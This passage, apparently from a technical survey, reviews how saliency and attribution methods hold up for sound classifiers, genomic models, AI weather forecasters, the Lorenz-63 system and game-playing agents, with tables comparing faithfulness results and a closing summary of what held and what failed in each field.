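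*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) instead assigns importance to wavelets, short waves that each have a position in time and a scale. A sound is a sum of wavelets, and the method computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the amount of each one.

The simplest wavelets describe two neighbouring readings by their average, a, and half their difference, d, so the readings are a + d and a − d. If the gradient is 3 for the first reading and −3 for the second, the gradient for a is 3 − 3 = 0 and the gradient for d is 3 + 3 = 6. The model therefore responds to a rapid change in pressure and not to its average level, which is hard to see from the two separate gradients.

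Kasmi and colleagues compared wavelets with standard methods on 400 clips of everyday sounds and on a set of urban recordings:

| Method | Insertion, everyday (higher is better) | Deletion, everyday (lower is better) | Insertion, urban | Deletion, urban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.267 | 0.047 | 0.732 | 0.581 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.251 | 0.067 | 0.682 | 0.567 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.274 | 0.201 | 0.600 | 0.573 |
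| Wavelets with SmoothGrad | 0.449 | 0.252 | 0.598 | 0.674 |
| Wavelets with Integrated Gradients | 0.436 | 0.260 | 0.591 | 0.666 |

On everyday sounds, wavelets had the best insertion scores but the worst deletion scores. On urban recordings, they did worse than ordinary Integrated Gradients on both measures. Kasmi and colleagues also subtract deletion from insertion to get a single faithfulness score. For everyday sounds, this score is 0.220 for Integrated Gradients and 0.197 for the better wavelet method. The printed value for Integrated Gradients is 0.264, which doesn't match the paper's formula, but Integrated Gradients scores higher with either value.

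Wavelets did much better in a test that kept only the highlighted part of the sound. The classifier gave the same answer as for the full clip on 72% of everyday clips with wavelets and SmoothGrad, compared with 22% for Integrated Gradients. On urban recordings the figures were 88% and 0%. So wavelets are better at finding a part of the sound that is enough to produce the prediction, while Integrated Gradients is often better at finding the parts whose removal changes it. The comparison doesn't include maps of raw waveforms.

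An advantage of sound is that people can listen to an explanation. Kasmi and colleagues added equally loud white noise to a recording of a crow's call, then rebuilt the sound from only the most important wavelets, which removed much of the noise. However, they say their way of choosing wavelets is not suitable for producing explanations people can listen to.

Receptive fields also work differently for sound. Very deep image networks have very large receptive fields, which does little harm on photographs. In 2019, Koutini and colleagues found that such networks did no better than simpler ones at recognising acoustic scenes, such as a park or a metro station. Limiting the deep networks' receptive fields raised their accuracy, but making the fields very small lowered it. One possible reason is that moving a pattern up in a spectrogram raises its pitch, whereas a dog moved up in a photograph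 is still a dog. A unit that covers all frequencies can memorise the whole spectrum of a training clip.

### Genomes and proteins

DNA is a sequence of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, that people can't interpret just by looking at it. But biologists know many motifs, which are short patterns of letters that particular proteins bind to, switching genes on or off. They can therefore interpret a saliency map that highlights a known motif.

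The most direct method for DNA is to simulate a mutation at every position. For a sequence of 1,000 letters, this means running the model on 3,000 altered sequences, each with one letter replaced by one of the three others. The method needs no baseline, because every altered sequence is ordinary DNA. Like occlusion, it misses a motif that appears twice if either copy alone is enough for the model's prediction.

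DeepLIFT is faster but needs a baseline. DNA has no blank letter, so researchers often use a shuffled copy of the sequence, which keeps the proportions of the letters but destroys the motifs. DeepLIFT's developers also built TF-MoDISco to summarise thousands of such maps. It cuts out the high-scoring stretches, groups similar ones, aligns them and averages each group into a motif.

Gradient maps of DNA need a correction that gradient maps of photographs don't. Models represent each position in a sequence by four numbers, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the other three. If we add 0.5 to all four weights at one position in a linear model and subtract 0.5 from the bias, every real sequence keeps the same score, because exactly one of the four numbers is 1. But all four entries of the gradient at that position rise by 0.5. Part of the gradient therefore reflects how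 the model behaves on inputs that can't exist, such as a position with two letters or none.

In 2023, Majdandzic and colleagues showed that this adds noise to the maps of many genomic models. They proposed subtracting the average of the four gradient entries at each position:

| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Corrected gradient | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

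If the sequence has a C here, gradient times input gives it 0.5 before the correction and 0 afterwards. In a linear model, 0 is the better value, because replacing the C with another letter at random would not, on average, change the score.

First-layer filters are also easier to interpret than in most networks, because a filter ten letters wide is a table of weights for each letter at each position. Researchers often compare these filters with catalogues of known motifs. Koo and Eddy found in 2019 that the network's design determines whether this works. If the next layer keeps only the strongest match within a wide stretch, the filters tend to learn complete motifs. If it keeps more detail about position, they can learn fragments that later layers assemble. A filter that matches no known motif may therefore have learned part of one.

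Unlike researchers in the other fields, those in genomics can test a map in the laboratory. Avsec and colleagues did this in 2021 with BPNet, a network that predicts where four proteins bind to DNA in mouse stem cells. Their DeepLIFT maps suggested that some of these proteins help others to bind but not the reverse, and mutating the motifs in real cells supported this. In 2022, de Almeida and colleagues tested rules from a model of fruit-fly DNA on more than 40,000 natural and altered sequences. Like the experiments in which optimised images drove real neurons in mice and monkeys, this test would have exposed a result that was only a quirk of the model.

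Newer models cover much more DNA. AlphaGenome, Google DeepMind's 2025 model, takes in a million letters, so mutating every position would require three million runs. Researchers instead mutate short stretches. In some leukaemia patients, mutations near a gene called TAL1 switch it on. AlphaGenome predicted this, and mutating nearby letters in its input pointed to a binding site that the patients' mutations create for a protein called MYB. Laboratory work had already identified this site. Researchers also used a sparse autoencoder on Evo 2, a 2025 model that was trained on unlabelled DNA, and found features that match the boundaries of genes' coding regions.

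A model that has learned a correct motif can still make wrong predictions about individual people. In 2023, two teams tested models on the genomes of individuals and found that the models often got the direction of a difference wrong, predicting more gene activity where there was less. A faithful map of such a model will show which DNA letters were responsible for the prediction, but it could still mislead a doctor who used it to judge a patient's mutation.

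Researchers can apply the same approach to proteins, using 20 amino acids instead of four letters. A protein 300 amino acids long has 5,700 possible single replacements. Laboratories can measure the effects of thousands of them in one experiment, and researchers use the results to test models' predictions.

### Weather forecasts as sensitivity maps

An AI weather model takes in the state of the atmosphere, predicts its state some hours later, and then uses that prediction as its next input. To make a saliency map, a researcher picks one number from the forecast, such as the energy of the wind over the Bay of Biscay in 36 hours, and computes its gradient with respect to the temperature, wind and humidity at the start of the forecast.

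Meteorologists call this a sensitivity map, and they made such maps long before AI forecasts. They used adjoint models, which carry gradients backwards through the equations of a physical weather model. Adjoint models are hard to write and maintain, whereas software computes a neural network's gradients automatically. *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models* (2025) extends this approach to generative climate models and reports that the work takes minutes or hours on a graphics processor instead of days or weeks on a supercomputer. It checks the gradients against how the model's output changes when an input is altered slightly, so a gradient can pass the check even if the model misrepresents the climate.

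CW3E's *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025) summarises an encouraging early comparison between an AI weather model and a physical adjoint model, using Xynthia, a cyclone that struck western Europe in 2010. The two models' sensitivity maps showed consistent patterns. Both highlighted a narrow band of moist air as important for the storm's growth, although the AI maps were smoother. But the study covers a single storm, and its main figure uses different colour scales for the two models, so it shows that the patterns match in shape more than in size.

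Other AI models did worse. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) examined the gradients of GraphCast, a neural network, and NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned parts. According to a 2026 review, the paper's comparison with a physical model showed that GraphCast's gradient maps kept a false sensitivity where the researchers had introduced a disturbance, lacked the expected pattern upwind, and overstated the effect of moisture about tenfold. NeuralGCM's maps were noisy from one altitude to the next.

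### Accurate forecasts with wrong sensitivities

A weakness of comparisons like these is that the AI model and the physical model also differ in resolution, variables and other respects. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) removed these differences in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*. They simulated a fluid heated from below and cooled from above, trained four networks on the simulation, and compared the networks' gradients with those from an adjoint of the same simulation. The target was the average temperature in a small region 20 steps ahead.

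All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps, but their sensitivity maps differed far more. In the table, a relative error of 0 means a perfect map, and a similarity of 1 means the map has exactly the right pattern.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative error of the map | Similarity to the adjoint's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
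| Swin Transformer | 2 | About 2 | About 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | About 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | About 2 | About 0.3 |

A blank map would have a relative error of 1, and three of the four networks produced maps with a higher error than that. Swin Transformer was the second-best forecaster, but its map was no better than the worst forecaster's.

When Chen and colleagues made small changes to the starting state, each network's output changed almost exactly as its own gradient predicted. The maps therefore described the networks accurately, but the networks had learned the wrong response to small changes. They had been trained only to predict the next state. The errors matter because forecasters use such responses to estimate how uncertainty in today's measurements affects tomorrow's forecast.

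For most real systems, no matching adjoint exists. Chen and colleagues therefore tested a model of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, in three other ways. The average map for 11 El Niño events stayed similar when they left out any of the strongest events. The gradients predicted how the model responded to larger changes. The maps also showed known early signs, such as warming in the eastern Pacific and westerly winds from about nine months before. The researchers describe this last result, a form of plausibility, as consistency with established science rather than direct validation.

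### Three equations with known answers

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, the review that describes Tian's results, also tests saliency methods on a system simple enough to have exact answers. The Lorenz-63 system is a famous model of chaos with three variables, x, y and z. One of its equations is

dx/dt = 10 × (y − x)

Raising y by 1 increases the growth rate of x by 10, and raising x by 1 reduces it by 10, so the gradient is (−10, 10, 0) in every state. Gradient times input gives −50, 50 and 0 when x and y are both 5, but only zeros when both are 0. However, small changes matter most near x = y = 0, because there they decide which of two very different paths the system takes.

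Higgs and colleagues trained a network to predict the system a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly. They then applied each method's formula to the equations instead of the network, which gave a physical answer for each type of method. The methods fell into three groups:

- plain gradients
- gradient times input and LRP
- Integrated Gradients and Shapley values

Most methods closely matched the physical answer for their own group but not the answers for the other groups. Scores from plain gradients and gradient times input were almost uncorrelated. The exception was an LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions, which differed even from the rest of its own group. Such rules can suit a classifier when the aim is to find evidence for a class, but weather depends on a balance between opposing effects.

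The network's explanations were often least accurate where its forecasts were best. In stable states, small errors don't grow, so a network can get the effect of a small change wrong and still predict well. In unstable states, forecasts were worse, but the network had to learn which small changes mattered. Good forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the explanation is accurate, especially in stable states.

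In a chaotic system, a slight change in the input may correctly cause a large change in the saliency map. This affects how to judge a map's stability, because researchers often prefer methods whose maps barely change when the input changes slightly.

Removal methods are harder to apply to weather data because the variables depend on one another. Removing a storm's low pressure but keeping its winds produces a physically impossible state, much as greying out part of a photograph produces an unfamiliar image. Higgs and colleagues suggest changing linked variables together.

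### Baselines that ask different questions

Climate data can have several sensible baselines. Higgs and colleagues describe work by Mamalakis and colleagues in 2023 on a network that predicts the average global temperature for a year from a map of temperatures. They explained the prediction for 2022 with three baselines:

| Baseline | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Why 15.4°C and not 0°C? | Broad areas in and near the tropics |
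| Average for 1850 to 1880 | Why was 2022 warmer than before industrialisation? | Land and oceans at middle latitudes |
| 2025 | Why was 2022 cooler by 0.3°C? | Small values, with no clear El Niño pattern |

All three maps can be correct, so researchers have to state which baseline they used.

In 2022, the same group built artificial climate data in which the target was a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so the true contribution of each input was known. This benchmark confirmed that sensitivity and contribution are different quantities, but it can't test how well methods divide credit between interacting inputs, because its inputs don't interact. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are also guaranteed to agree for a model that only adds up separate effects, if they use the same baseline. Their agreement in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how they behave on real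 weather data.

### Is the error in the input or in the weights?

Researchers can also use gradients to correct a forecast. In earlier work, Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast's gradients to adjust the starting state of the atmosphere until the forecast matched what later happened. Across 732 starting dates, this reduced the average error of ten-day forecasts by 86%. Higgs and colleagues present this as a way to expose errors in ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that supplied the starting states.

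When Pangu-Weather, another AI forecaster, started from the same adjusted states, its average improvement peaked at only 21%. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) therefore suspect that some of the adjustments compensated for faults in GraphCast. They found that slightly correcting GraphCast's weights, without changing the starting state, improved its forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state did. Mixtures of the two corrections also worked about equally well, so we can't tell from the improvement alone whether the starting state or the weights were wrong.

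To separate them, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. Otherwise, they could change only GraphCast's weights. The gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%, and GraphCast's forecasts improved about as much as before. A change that helps both models is more likely to be a real correction to the weather data, but this isn't certain because both models learned from ERA5 and may share some of its errors.

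### Game-playing agents

Researchers have also used saliency maps to speculate about what game-playing agents intend. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and good players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Maps of trained agents often highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the agents aim for it.

In 2020, Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested this by editing the game. They moved the tunnel to another part of the wall, and the highlight should have followed if the agent recognised tunnels. It did not follow consistently, so the highlight depended at least partly on location. They recommend using saliency maps to suggest explanations of an agent's behaviour, then testing those explanations by changing the game.

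### What held and what failed

| Field | Method | What held | What failed | How researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | Ten saliency methods | Finding the right time steps | Finding the right features within them | Artificial data with known informative cells |
| Sound | Gradients of wavelets | Finding a part that is enough for the prediction | Deletion scores, and both scores on urban recordings | Removing and restoring parts of the sound |
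| Genomes | Mutating positions, DeepLIFT and motifs | Recovering motifs and some rules for how proteins bind | Direction of differences between people | Mutations in living cells, and people's measured gene activity |
| Weather and fluids | Gradients | Patterns for cyclone Xynthia, and one of four fluid models | Three accurate fluid models, and GraphCast's moisture sensitivity | Physical adjoint models |
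| Lorenz-63 | Gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values | Most methods matched the physical answer for their own group | Accuracy of explanations in stable states | Exact equations |
| Games | Saliency maps of agents | Suggesting explanations to test | The story about tunnels in Breakout | Editing the game |
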